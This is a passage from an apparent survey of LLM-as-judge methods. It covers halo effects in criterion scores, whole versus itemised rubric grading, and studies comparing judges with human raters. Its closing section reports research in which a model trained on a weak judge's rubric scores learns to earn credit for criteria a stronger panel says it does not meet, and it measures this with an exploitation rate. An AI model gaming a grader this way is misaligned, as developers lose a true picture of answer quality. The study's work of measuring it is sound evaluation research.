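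The second test damaged one trait of a text at a time. Judges whose overall scores closely fitted a weighted sum of their criterion scores did not respond to this damage as the weighted sum would predict. The overall scores looked as if the judge had added up separate assessments, but damaging a trait it was supposedly assessing had little effect on them.

### Why a high R-squared does not prove composition

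A judge can get a high $R^2$ without assessing any criterion. Suppose it reads an essay, forms one general impression $g$, and reports $g$ as its overall verdict. When the prompt asks for $k$ criterion scores, it reports $g$ plus a random error each time, so the score on criterion $j$ is $g + e_j$. Let $g$ have variance $\sigma_g^2$ across essays, and let each error be independent with variance $\sigma_e^2$.

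All $k$ scores are equally good copies of the impression, so the best prediction of the verdict uses their average. Averaging divides the error variance by $k$, which gives the average a variance of $\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2/k$. Its covariance with the verdict is $\sigma_g^2$. $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the two:

$$R^2 = \frac{(\sigma_g^2)^2}{\sigma_g^2\,(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2/k)} = \frac{k}{k + \sigma_e^2/\sigma_g^2}$$

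With five criteria and equal variances, this is 5/6, or 0.83, which is near the middle of Bhat and Varma's range. Five criteria would produce their whole range if the error variance ran from about 0.35 to 1.6 times the variance of the impression. With equal variances, any two criteria would have a correlation of only 0.5, which a tester might take as a sign that the judge distinguishes between them.

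The formula also implies that a longer rubric raises $R^2$ even if the judge stays the same. With 11 criteria, the median in HealthBench, $R^2$ would be 0.92, because 11 noisy copies of an impression give a better estimate of it than five do. So adherence figures for rubrics of different lengths aren't directly comparable.

If the verdict also has random error, with variance $\sigma_v^2$, the result has to be multiplied by $\sigma_g^2/(\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_v^2)$. When all three variances are equal, $R^2$ drops from 0.83 to 0.42, which is roughly what QwQ-32B scored. The drop reflects only how consistently the judge reports its impression, since in this example it never combines the criterion scores to reach a verdict.

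The fitted weights would also be misleading. If the judge's scores are noisier on some criteria than on others, the regression gives each criterion a weight inversely proportional to its error variance, so the criterion that appears most important would be the one with the least random error. This could explain why the trait orderings in Bhat and Varma's data are so weakly related to the human ones, although a human ordering inferred by regression can be wrong for the same reason.

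Changing the text is a better test of whether a verdict follows from criterion scores than any regression. Suppose a tester removes the evidence from an essay's argument but leaves the grammar alone. A judge that builds its verdict from the criterion scores should lower its evidence score, keep its grammar score, and lower its verdict in proportion to the weight it gives evidence. A judge that scores from a single overall impression would lower every score and the verdict a little, or change none of them. Bhat and Varma's damage test is therefore more informative than their $R^2$, though a weak response can also mean that the damage was too slight to matter.

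### Halo in criterion scores

It is hard to tell from correlations alone whether the criterion scores are separate judgments, because an answer that is good in one way is often good in others. The first set of models on Arena-Hard Auto ranged from GPT-4 to OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022 whose answers would be poor on almost any criterion, so some of the 0.93 correlation must come from differences in the quality of the answers.

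*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows how easily a statistic of this kind can reflect the answers being judged while appearing to describe the judge. The paper reports KR-20, a standard measure of how strongly a set of yes-or-no items vary together. KR-20 was 0.5223 for Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.5231 for reference verdicts with no scoring errors. If it measured the judge's reliability, a perfect judge would be about as unreliable as Haiku 4.5.

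In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate summaries of news articles on four qualities in a single reply. Two of them were coherence (how well the sentences fit together) and consistency (whether the summary matches the facts in the article). A summary can easily have one without the other. On the same summaries, the correlation between the two scores was 0.315 for human experts and 0.979 for GPT-4.

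They also moved coherence to different places in the list, this time using GPT-3.5. Its coherence scores agreed best with the experts' when coherence came first (a Kendall's tau of 0.400) and less well when it came third (0.359) or fourth (0.368). The effect is small, but it suggests that scores the model has already written influence the ones that follow, since a shared general impression wouldn't depend on the order. These were 2023 models, so the size of either effect is weak evidence about current judges.

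*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) provides the most careful recent measurement, in an audit whose hypotheses and methods were fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from four providers each scored 977 practice essays three times on the five official competencies of ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. To separate halo from real differences in quality, Sunkavalli fitted a model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the competency. Residual halo is the average correlation between competencies after these predictions are subtracted from the scores. If a judge gives one essay higher scores than predicted on grammar, argument and structure, that adds to its residual halo.

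Residual halo averaged 0.264, ranging from 0.15 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Newer versions didn't reliably show less halo. It fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between two generations of Meta's Llama but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between two versions of Nova Lite.

Whether AI judges show more halo than human raters depends on the comparison. The planned comparison used trained raters who had scored two sets of English essays. Their halo averaged 0.148, so the AI judges exceeded it by 0.116, just above the margin of 0.10 that Sunkavalli had set in advance. But the human average combined one set with almost no halo and another with 0.26, and the AI judges and human raters had scored different essays in different languages. When Sunkavalli had AI judges score the same English essays on the same traits, they showed less halo than the human raters. On one set, the judges' median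 was 0.19, compared with 0.36 and 0.47 for the two human raters. On the other, it was 0.37, compared with 0.53 and 0.59.

The human raters' scores were the same in both analyses, yet their measured halo rose from a range of 0 to 0.26 in the first to 0.36 to 0.59 in the second. This is probably because the second analysis estimated each essay's quality from the AI judges and human raters together, and the AI judges outnumbered the humans. A human who liked an essay more than the AI judges did would then score it above the prediction on every trait, which counts as halo. The second comparison may therefore make the AI judges look better than they should. Sunkavalli considers the question open and adds that the second analysis might never have happened if the first result had been favorable.

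Agreement with human criterion scores doesn't show that a judge assesses the criteria separately, either. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) examined the grading of language learners' writing, using texts that people had scored on several aspects. When the researchers asked language models only for an overall score, that score correlated strongly with the human scores for individual aspects, sometimes more strongly than the models' scores for those aspects did. A judge could therefore seem good at grading one aspect when its score reflects only the writer's general proficiency. The human aspect scores may contain halo too, which would make this more likely.

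### One call or many

Sunkavalli also tested Autorubric's remedy, a separate call for each criterion, on the six cheapest judges. Halo fell for five of the six judges, and the median fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Some halo may remain because each call still includes the whole essay.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judging all criteria in one call with judging each criterion in a separate call, using 500 HealthBench conversations with up to ten criteria each. Qwen3-32B's complete set of verdicts was the same under both methods in only 36% of conversations. The figure was 22% for Qwen3-8B and 8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

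Qwen3-32B's verdicts on individual criteria agreed 88.7% of the time, so the 36% figure makes them look less consistent than they are. If each verdict had an independent 11.3% chance of flipping, 34% of conversations with nine criteria would have no flips, which is close to 36%. The flips are therefore scattered across conversations. A single flip can still matter. In the chest-pain example, changing only the finding on whether the reply says to call emergency services immediately would raise the score from 0.06 to 0.65.

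The study attributes the flips to interference between criteria, because repeating the same prompt with different random seeds gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time. But if the repeats used the same setting as the main tests, which left no randomness in the model's replies, that agreement is weak evidence. Close calls might flip after any change to the prompt, and the study found that reordering the criteria could flip a verdict. A count of flips also doesn't show their direction, which matters because a halo effect should make the verdicts in one conversation more alike, while general sensitivity to the prompt would move them either way.

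The study's remedy is to train a judge to reproduce its own separate verdicts when it sees the whole list. On a set of scientific questions, this raised the share of exact matches for Qwen3-8B from 22% to 59%, but it made no difference for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. The training assumes that the separate verdicts are better. That is plausible, but a judge that sees only one criterion at a time can miss context that the other criteria would supply.

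Whether criteria are judged separately or together seems to matter less for average results. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on about 5,000 combinations of an answer and a criterion, once with separate calls and once with the whole rubric in a single call. Both times, they asked for a verdict on every criterion. Their main conclusions, about how these models compare with cheaper classifiers, were the same either way. Similarly, Feuer and colleagues found that judging a criterion in isolation on Arena-Hard Auto changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of models mostly intact. As with Singer and LeMahieu's average scores, disagreements on single answers may have cancelled out.

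More capable models won't necessarily solve the problem. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites work in which larger reasoning models were more vulnerable to entanglement between criteria. Sunkavalli's audit found no such pattern, and the large Claude Opus models had less halo than several cheap ones. But the audit limited each reply to 100 tokens, which leaves little room for written reasoning, so it would have missed any entanglement that arises while a model reasons about several criteria at once.

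### Same criteria, different winner

Even if a judge scores every criterion separately and well, its verdict depends on how it weighs them. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 judges each choose the better answer in 50,013 pairs. In separate calls, each judge also compared the answers on 87 attributes, such as clarity, specificity and factual accuracy. They ran each attribute comparison twice, once with each answer first, for a total of 182.7 million calls.

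Cao and colleagues excluded two judges that strongly favored a position, then compared the remaining judges in pairs. Pairs that had chosen different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for pairs that had chosen the same winner. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which of two home workout plans was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. In a small test on 21 disputed cases, seven people similarly agreed on 92.8% of attributes but only 57.6% of winners.

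Cao and colleagues call this a hidden consensus, but the average obscures weaker agreement on two of the attributes that most influence the verdict. Judges that chose different winners agreed 91.5% of the time on harmfulness, but only 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct and 64.2% on factual accuracy, where guessing would give about 50%. Many disagreements about the winner could therefore be about the facts, with agreement on dozens of less important attributes raising the average. The figures also exclude any attribute on which a judge's preference changed when the answers swapped places, and these attributes are likely to be the contested ones.

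A stricter test kept only cases with at least 20 attributes that both judges had judged consistently, and where they agreed on all of those attributes. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. They may have weighted the attributes differently, or the deciding attribute may have been one the test excluded because a judge was inconsistent on it.

Cao and colleagues then fitted weights that predict each judge's verdicts from its attribute judgments, much as schematic adherence does. The weights predicted about 82% of verdicts. Fitting them to two halves of the data gave nearly the same weights, with a reliability of at least 0.91. The weights differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.61. For instance, Google's Gemma 4 31B weighted following instructions above correctness, while the older Gemma 3 27B weighted empathy above correctness.

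A regression like this may not show that a judge's verdicts come from its criterion scores. When Cao and colleagues replaced each judge's own attribute judgments with a common set, the predictions were almost exactly as accurate (82.0% and 82.2%). If the verdicts came from a judge's own scores, those scores should predict them better than a shared set does. They didn't, which suggests that scores predict verdicts largely because both depend on the same answers. The comparison is limited evidence, though, because the judges agreed closely and the two sets of judgments were therefore similar.

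Writing the criteria into the prompt doesn't make a judge apply the intended weights. For each of four judges, the researchers picked the six attributes that best predicted a set of reference labels and gave them to the judge as a rubric. The original attribute judgments then predicted the judge's verdicts less well than they had without the rubric. The rubric may have changed how the judge saw the answers or introduced other considerations. Verdicts calculated from fixed attribute judgments and fitted weights matched the reference labels better for three of the judges and about equally well for the fourth.

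Judges can also recognize a fault and penalize it too lightly. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had four models grade 224 answers by high-school students to mathematics exam questions. Each model had to check the student's steps against a marking scheme and identify what was right and wrong before adding up a score. Mao and colleagues examined the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score differed from the expert's by two points or more. In 26 of them, the judge and the expert disagreed about how serious an error was. Typically, the student had made a calculation error and the judge gave partial credit for the steps that followed, where the marking scheme allowed none. The judge may well have noticed the error in such cases. In another 20 answers, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic, such as a missing condition. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual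 notation.

Mao and colleagues say the judge rewards work that is "roughly correct". It is fair to call this a mistake here because human markers applied the scheme almost identically. When a second person regraded 50 of the answers, the two scores matched on 82% and never differed by two points or more.

Experts don't always agree so closely on how many points to deduct for a fault. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 23 AI judges graded essays from the Thai bar exam. On three disputed answers, one examiner gave only one or two points, while the other two were much more generous. All but one of the AI judges agreed with the generous examiners. Those 22 judges would seem too lenient on a serious fault if compared with the strict examiner, even though their scores were about right by the other two examiners' standards.

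## Accuracy of whole and itemised judging without optimisation pressure

As with the Thai bar essays, the result of any accuracy test depends on its standard, which is usually experts' scores or labels fixed in advance. The simplest tests use ordinary answers, with no selection or training to raise the judge's scores. Even with such answers, overall ratings are more accurate in some studies and itemised ratings in others, partly because the studies test different claims.

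People who say rubrics make judges more accurate may mean that giving the judge criteria helps, even if it still returns one rating. They may instead mean that scoring each criterion separately and adding up the results helps, or that longer, more detailed instructions help. Replacing "rate this answer from 1 to 10" with a dozen yes-or-no questions and a page of guidance makes all three changes at once, so a better result wouldn't show which one was responsible.

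### Criteria, separate scoring and length

*DEER* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written research reports, comes close to isolating the effect of criteria because it added parts of the rubric one step at a time. Five AI judges' scores correlated fairly well with experts' scores when the judges rated overall quality, with or without a few broad dimensions to consider. The correlation fell when the rubric split those dimensions into many small items. It was highest once the judges had expert guidance on what to look for in the particular task, which gave them knowledge they lacked. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites a similar result from programming, where rubrics written for one question far outperformed generic criteria.

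Model-written criteria are less dependable. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) removed items from AI-generated checklists to see how each one affected agreement with people. In the checklists that had lowered agreement, about 40% of the items were harmful, meaning agreement rose without them. Some of these would look harmful by chance, since removing any item shifts agreement slightly up or down.

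*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) tested separate scoring with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models checked whether an answer followed each part of an instruction, either all in one call or with one call per part. Separate calls raised GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.17 to 0.46 (Kendall's tau) and Llama's from 0.17 to 0.45. In the single call, both models too readily marked parts as followed. Separate calls also helped in most essay comparisons, but by much less.

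However, GPT-4o's single overall rating agreed with people's overall ratings at 0.54, or 0.59 when the prompt included three examples. This doesn't prove that the overall rating was better, because Huynh and colleagues compared each kind of score with its own human labels, and people may have labelled one kind more consistently than the other. But a gain from separate calls is not necessarily a gain over one overall rating.

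Longer instructions can improve a judge's overall scores but worsen its scores for separate traits. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave five open models either a short prompt with only the names of the traits and the scale, or a long one with the full rubric. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which penalizes large errors more than small ones. For the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, the long prompt raised agreement on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60. When the model had to score six traits, the long prompt lowered average agreement from 0.32 to 0.24. Kucia and colleagues suspect that the 30 descriptions in the rubric, one for each of five levels on six traits, interfere with one another.

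A prompt's content also matters more than its length. When Huynh and colleagues cut the number of sample essays in an overall-score prompt from 10–18 to three, GPT-4o's agreement with people fell on two essay questions and rose on a third. Only the samples for the two questions where agreement fell had come with explanations of their scores.

### Five grading methods at RAND

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, provide the broadest comparison of designs. Working at RAND, a US research organization, they tested five methods with five judges on four sets of answers that people had graded:

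- PERSUADE, with 235 school essays scored from 1 to 6.
- HarmBench, with 596 replies to harmful requests, scored by adding up three people's verdicts on whether the model had complied.
- BioTAQ, with 48 answers to specialized biology questions.
- TwistDNA, with 70 records of AI agents trying to order DNA, scored from 0 to 6.

The simplest of the five methods, called single rubric, is a form of whole-rubric scoring in which the prompt describes what each score means. Dev and colleagues report that it cut the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale, the largest and most consistent improvement of the five.

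That reduction shows mainly that better models grade better. It is weak evidence about rubric design because the baselines, Prometheus 1 (an older open model trained for grading) and GPT-4.1 nano, were weaker models that also used the single-rubric prompt. Comparing the methods requires looking at the same judge using each of them. The table gives average error as a percentage of the scale, first for the single rubric and then for the method that split it up.

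| Judge | Essays: single / tree | Harmful requests: single / tree | Biology: single / list | DNA orders: single / list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 / 13.6 | 9.8 / 23.5 | 12.0 / 14.4 | 3.8 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 / 15.5 | 10.5 / 19.6 | 13.1 / 14.6 | 4.5 / 7.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 / 14.2 | 11.4 / 21.8 | 15.2 / 13.6 | 4.1 / 8.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 / 16.7 | 14.6 / 25.1 | 17.5 / 14.8 | 10.5 / 13.1 |
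| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 / 18.0 | 13.3 / 38.7 | 26.3 / 15.5 | 6.0 / 8.1 |

The "tree" in the first two comparisons is what Dev and colleagues call criteria decomposition. They had another model, o4-mini, turn the human rubric into a small hierarchy, with two criteria for essays and three for HarmBench, each divided into three parts. An algorithm then chose the weights that gave the smallest error on 85 synthetic answers. GPT-4.1 had written these answers to earn particular scores, and the pipeline kept only those that o4-mini scored as intended. A person reviewed the criteria and weights but changed nothing.

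The tree did worse with every judge, though only negligibly for GPT-4.1 on essays. Dev and colleagues think the method fitted the synthetic answers too closely. The result is therefore evidence against criteria written by a model and weighted on model-written answers, and it may not apply to criteria written by experts. The HarmBench labels may also have disadvantaged the tree. An answer gets the top score if all three people say that the model complied, so a judge that finds two thirds of the weighted parts present will be off by a third of the scale, even if it has noticed everything that matters.

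The "list" method is a better test of separate scoring because it kept the existing rubric. On BioTAQ, the experts listed between 1 and 22 things each answer should contain. The judge checked one item per call, and a program counted how many were present. This reduced the error of the three smaller models, most of all Claude 3.5 Haiku, and slightly increased the error of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in a single prompt. Gunjal and colleagues likewise report that rubrics help smaller judges track human preferences. But with only 48 answers, most of the BioTAQ differences are within the margin of error. On TwistDNA, the list method increased every judge's error.

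RAND also tested longer instructions through metaprompting, in which a model rewrote the rubric with more detailed rules, examples and a role for the judge to play. This made little difference to most judges on essays, but on HarmBench it raised GPT-4.1's error from 10% to 44%. Four of the five judges ended up with almost exactly the same error, which suggests that the rewritten rubric had a specific fault, not that longer instructions generally make judges less accurate.

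### Splitting the answer or the reference

Where a reference answer exists, the designer also has to choose whether to split the answer or the reference into items. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared both options with a holistic verdict, using the same judges and inputs, and instructions of similar detail. The judge had to decide whether a reference supported an answer fully, partially or not at all, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported. One prompt had the judge list the answer's claims and check each against the reference. Another had it list the reference's claims and check whether the answer covered them. A third asked for a holistic verdict and named the qualities to consider, including correctness and completeness.

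One of Zhang's questions asks for something that the Iranian carmaker Saipa manufactured. The reference lists five models (Shahin, Tiba, Saina, Quick and 151), and the answer lists only Shahin and Tiba. If the judge splits the answer into two claims, it finds both in the reference and scores the answer 2/2. If it splits the reference into five claims, it finds two of them in the answer and scores it 2/5. Claude Opus 4.6 called the answer fully supported when it split the answer, and partially supported under the other two prompts.

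The answer would still score 2/2 if the reference listed fifty models, because the judge checks only what the answer mentions. This measures precision, the share of the answer that is right, but not recall, the share of the reference that the answer covers. Splitting the reference instead measures recall but misses wrong additions, so an answer that listed all five models and added a Toyota would still score 5/5.

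Zhang's results follow this pattern. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on two datasets of 400 answers each. The questions in ASQA are ambiguous and have several correct answers, and the partially supported answers contain only half of those correct answers. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA are mostly common misconceptions that contradict the reference.

| Judge | ASQA: split answer | ASQA: holistic | ASQA: split reference | TruthfulQA: split answer | TruthfulQA: holistic |
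|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8 | 85.0 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5 | 72.0 | 93.3 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0 | 69.8 | 86.8 | 96.3 | 93.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 | 81.0 | not tested | 97.5 | 94.5 |

On ASQA, the holistic verdict was more accurate than splitting the answer by 7.25 to 15.5 points, and splitting the reference was more accurate than the holistic verdict by 12.5 to 21.3 points. Most of these differences came from the incomplete answers. GPT-4.1 recognized 16% of them when it split the answer, 47% with the holistic prompt and 87% when it split the reference. On TruthfulQA, a judge can recognize a misconception just by checking the answer's claims. Splitting the answer was ahead there for every judge, but the lead was statistically clear only for Gemini Flash Lite and Sonnet 4.6.

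The original prompt for splitting the answer didn't mention completeness, which could have explained its poor result on ASQA, so Zhang tried a version that did. On a sample of 50 ASQA answers, Opus 4.6's accuracy stayed at 78%, while three versions of the holistic prompt scored between 88% and 94%. Asking for completeness evidently doesn't make up for the missing list. Splitting both texts in one call didn't combine the advantages either. It was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone and used over 70% more tokens than the holistic prompt.

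However, the way Zhang built the dataset favors splitting the reference. An ASQA answer is labeled partial because it omits half of the reference's answers, and splitting the reference checks directly for such omissions. Zhang labeled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the built-in labels on nine, all from ASQA. One of the nine answered a question about when the states ratified the 13th Amendment and gave the correct date, December 6, 1865. Its built-in label was "partially supported" because the reference also covered the amendment's passage through Congress, but Zhang considered it supported.

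These nine answers reversed the ranking. Under the built-in labels, splitting the reference gave 55 to 59 correct verdicts out of 60 (depending on the judge), the holistic prompt gave 50 to 55, and splitting the answer gave 48 to 53. Under Zhang's labels, splitting the answer gave 54 or 55, the holistic prompt 52 or 53, and splitting the reference 50 to 52. This is weak evidence that splitting the answer is generally better, because it led the holistic prompt by only one or two answers and the labels came from one person, who may have seen the judges' verdicts. But the reversal shows that the large gaps on ASQA depend on counting every omission as a fault, even when the answer fully resolves the question.

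### Evidence for separate items

Court judgments are a natural source of rubric items because the court has already set out the issues and decided each one. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, used a language model to turn about 24,000 Korean judgments into trees of issues. In an insurance case, for example, whether the company must pay depends on whether the death was an accident, which depends on whether its cause was external. An AI judge checks whether another model's analysis of the case raises each issue and reaches the court's conclusion on it. The analysis earns 5 points for predicting the court's final order, up to 2 for raising the right issues, and up to 3 for deciding them as the court did.

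Lee and colleagues compared this with a single rating from 0 to 10. The judge giving the single rating could read the entire court judgment and had descriptions of what several scores meant, so the comparison was fair in that important respect. Every pair of AI judges tested agreed more closely on scores based on the issue trees than on the single rating. Some of this agreement probably comes from the final order, because half of the points depend on that one easily checked fact.

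The comparison also measured only agreement among AI judges. Lawyers graded 44 of the analyses using the issue trees. The GPT and Gemini judges agreed reasonably well with the lawyers, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.62 to 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two groups of lawyers agreed with each other at 0.87. But no lawyers used the 0-to-10 scale, so the study doesn't show which method is closer to expert judgment.

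*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) leaves the same question open. Three judges ranked 16 models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. The two judges that differed most gave the same rank to only 7 of the 16 models when they used single ratings, but to 14 when they scored about 13 yes-or-no items per conversation. The judges also saw a checklist when giving single ratings, so the comparison is a fairly clean test of separate scoring. All 16 ranks matched after the researchers removed a third of the items, but the researchers had chosen those items using the same models and judges.

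Agreement of this kind can hide a shared error. GPT-5.2 wrote the items in *Prosa* after seeing sample answers from itself and two other models, and it also ranked first. If the items favor its style, all three judges will reproduce that bias and still agree. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tested rubric edits made without human labels. Clearer wording made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people.

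Two other studies compare separate criteria with human judgments. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on training language models, describes a method for legal questions that splits both the answer and the reference into parts to measure precision and recall. A single AI rating had a correlation of only 0.35 with four legal experts' judgments, while a score from the split method that gave recall extra weight came much closer to the experts. In *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (2025), judges graded how well a document answered a search query on four criteria, such as topic and coverage, then combined the grades into one. This gave the strongest results on three datasets, and its ranking of search systems had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking from human grades.

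The relevance judges were more generous than people, but equally generous to every system, so the ranking did not change. As *RubricEval* (2026) points out, errors on single items carry over into the total, and how much they matter depends on their direction. Suppose one answer actually meets 70% of a long list of items and another meets 50%. A judge that wrongly marks a random tenth of the items will give them about 66% and 50%. A strict judge that misses a fifth of the items each answer meets will give them 56% and 40%. Both judges rank the answers correctly, but the strict judge puts the better answer below a pass mark of 60%.

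The direction of the error varies between tasks. In Lee and colleagues' study, AI judges were more lenient than lawyers, often because they treated similar legal concepts as the same. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which used rubrics for research plans, the judges were stricter than experts. They nearly always agreed when experts thought a plan failed an item, but they often failed items that experts thought it met.

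### Overall scores and traits in essays

An AI judge that agrees with human raters on overall scores may agree with them less on individual traits. In Kucia and colleagues' study, Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with human raters reached 0.60 on overall essay scores. On a different set of essays, written by English learners, its best agreement was 0.57 on cohesion but only 0.20 on grammar. The overall and trait results also come from different raters and scales, and human scores varied less on the learners' essays, which lowers agreement even when the judge's errors are the same size. The drop from 0.60 to 0.20 therefore can't be attributed to trait scoring alone.

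The model's errors on grammar came mostly from scoring too harshly. Its grammar scores averaged 1.04 points below people's on a five-point scale, and the average size of its errors was 1.06 points. These numbers are so close that almost none of its scores can have been too high, so adding about a point to each would remove much of the error. People may forgive mistakes that don't obscure the meaning. On another dataset, the same model's content scores were only 0.18 points too high on average, but agreement was just 0.39. Those errors went in both directions, so no fixed correction would help.

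Newer models have the same difficulty. Rao and Callison-Burch included a sample of the learners' essays in their 2026 comparison and had the judges score each trait in a separate call. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the exact human score 30% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash about 15%, while individual human raters matched the other raters' average 51% of the time. People put 36% of the scores in the top two levels, but none of these judges put more than about 4% there. Some of the gap comes from rounding, because nearly half of the human averages fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up.

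Those judges agreed with one another far more than with the human scores, which again suggests a shared error. Rao and Callison-Burch think the raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't mention. One of the cheaper classifiers in the comparison, Perplexity's Decider, did match the human raters' 51%, so the traits can be scored automatically. The researchers can't explain why it succeeded.

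Other essay studies are more favorable to trait scoring. Huynh and colleagues added context and three graded examples to GPT-4o's prompts and scored each trait in a separate call. On one essay question, the model's agreement with people ranged from 0.47 to 0.55 across traits, while its best agreement on the overall score was 0.44. That question had an unusually complicated overall rubric. On the other two questions, which had simpler overall rubrics, agreement on most traits was lower than on the overall score or about the same.

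*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) examined students' written answers in economics and medical education. On 91 of 103 criteria, replacing one human rater with an AI model didn't lower agreement within the group. This figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses the best model for each task, and the best model varied. The overall score was the sum of the criterion scores, and differences between raters partly evened out in the sum, so an overall score like this can look reliable even when some of the criterion scores are not.

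### Which tasks favor which design

For essays and other work that experts themselves judge as a whole, the best starting point is a single overall score from a capable model that has a clear description of each score level. In RAND's tests, splitting the rubric never clearly improved on this for the stronger models, and a single call is also cheaper. But a model split the rubric in those tests, and the newest judges were from 2025, so criteria written by experts might do better with a current model.

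Scoring items separately is more promising when experts can say in advance what a good answer must contain, such as a legal issue or a step in a laboratory method. In *PRBench* (2025), which covers high-stakes professional questions, GPT-4.1 agreed with experts on single criteria about as well as experts agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.61 against 0.59). Simple verdicts seem to work best. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), agreement between judges and people was about 20 points higher for "met or not met" than for a scale that also allowed partial credit, although some of that difference arises because a third option adds another way to disagree. Small models are the most likely to benefit from judging one item at a time.

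If a reference answer exists, the items should come from the reference when omissions matter and from the answer being judged when false claims matter. Both usually matter for medical advice. Zhang's results suggest that putting both checks in one prompt weakens the search for omissions, so two separate calls may be worth the extra compute, though Zhang didn't test this.

An overall score, however accurate, can't replace trait scores when the purpose is feedback on particular traits. The developer then has to compare the judge's score for each trait with human scores before relying on it. This doesn't always take much data. Kucia and colleagues could detect the models' harshness on grammar from only five of the learners' essays, but they needed more than 500 for overall scores, where Llama 3.1 70B was off by an average of 0.05 points.

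## Training on a rubric: criterion scores rise while holistic verdicts fall

The accuracy figures so far come from ordinary answers. Training a model on a judge's scores changes its answers, so a judge that grades the model accurately before training may grade it badly afterward.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI trained a model on rubric scores, then had three strong judges compare it with the untrained model. The judges usually preferred the trained model when they were given the rubric and the untrained model when they were not.

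### The training runs

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the small open model that Gunjal and colleagues also trained. One set of runs trained it on 12,519 medical questions, and another on 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. The policy wrote 16 answers to each question, and a training judge marked every criterion as met or not met. The reward for each answer was the weighted share of criteria it met.

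Each subject had two runs that differed only in the training judge. The weak judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Weak judges are common because they are cheap, which matters when one medical run involves grading about a million answers.

A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the policy's answers for evaluation only, not for training. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% in both subjects. The panel used the same rubrics and the same weighted sum as the training judges, so any gap between their totals must come from disagreements on individual criteria.

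### Credit for criteria the answer doesn't meet

With GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score rose much less and then stalled. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and had fallen to 0.36 at step 450. GPT-4o-mini's score peaked at or near the end of training, so a developer watching only that score would have seen no problem.

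This is verifier failure: the training judge credits criteria that stronger judges say are not met. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at what the policy had just learned. They tested it every 25 steps on 300 questions and picked out the criteria that the training judge credited now but hadn't credited at the previous test. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel members reject:

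$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{c \in A_t \cap R_t} w_c}{\sum_{c \in A_t} w_c}$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of criteria, across all 300 questions, that the training judge newly credits at test $t$. $R_t$ is the set that the whole panel rejects at that test, and $w_c$ is the weight of criterion $c$. If the policy gains credit for three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3, the exploitation rate is 30%. A criterion that only two of the three panel members reject is not in $R_t$.

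With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it did not trend upward and stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

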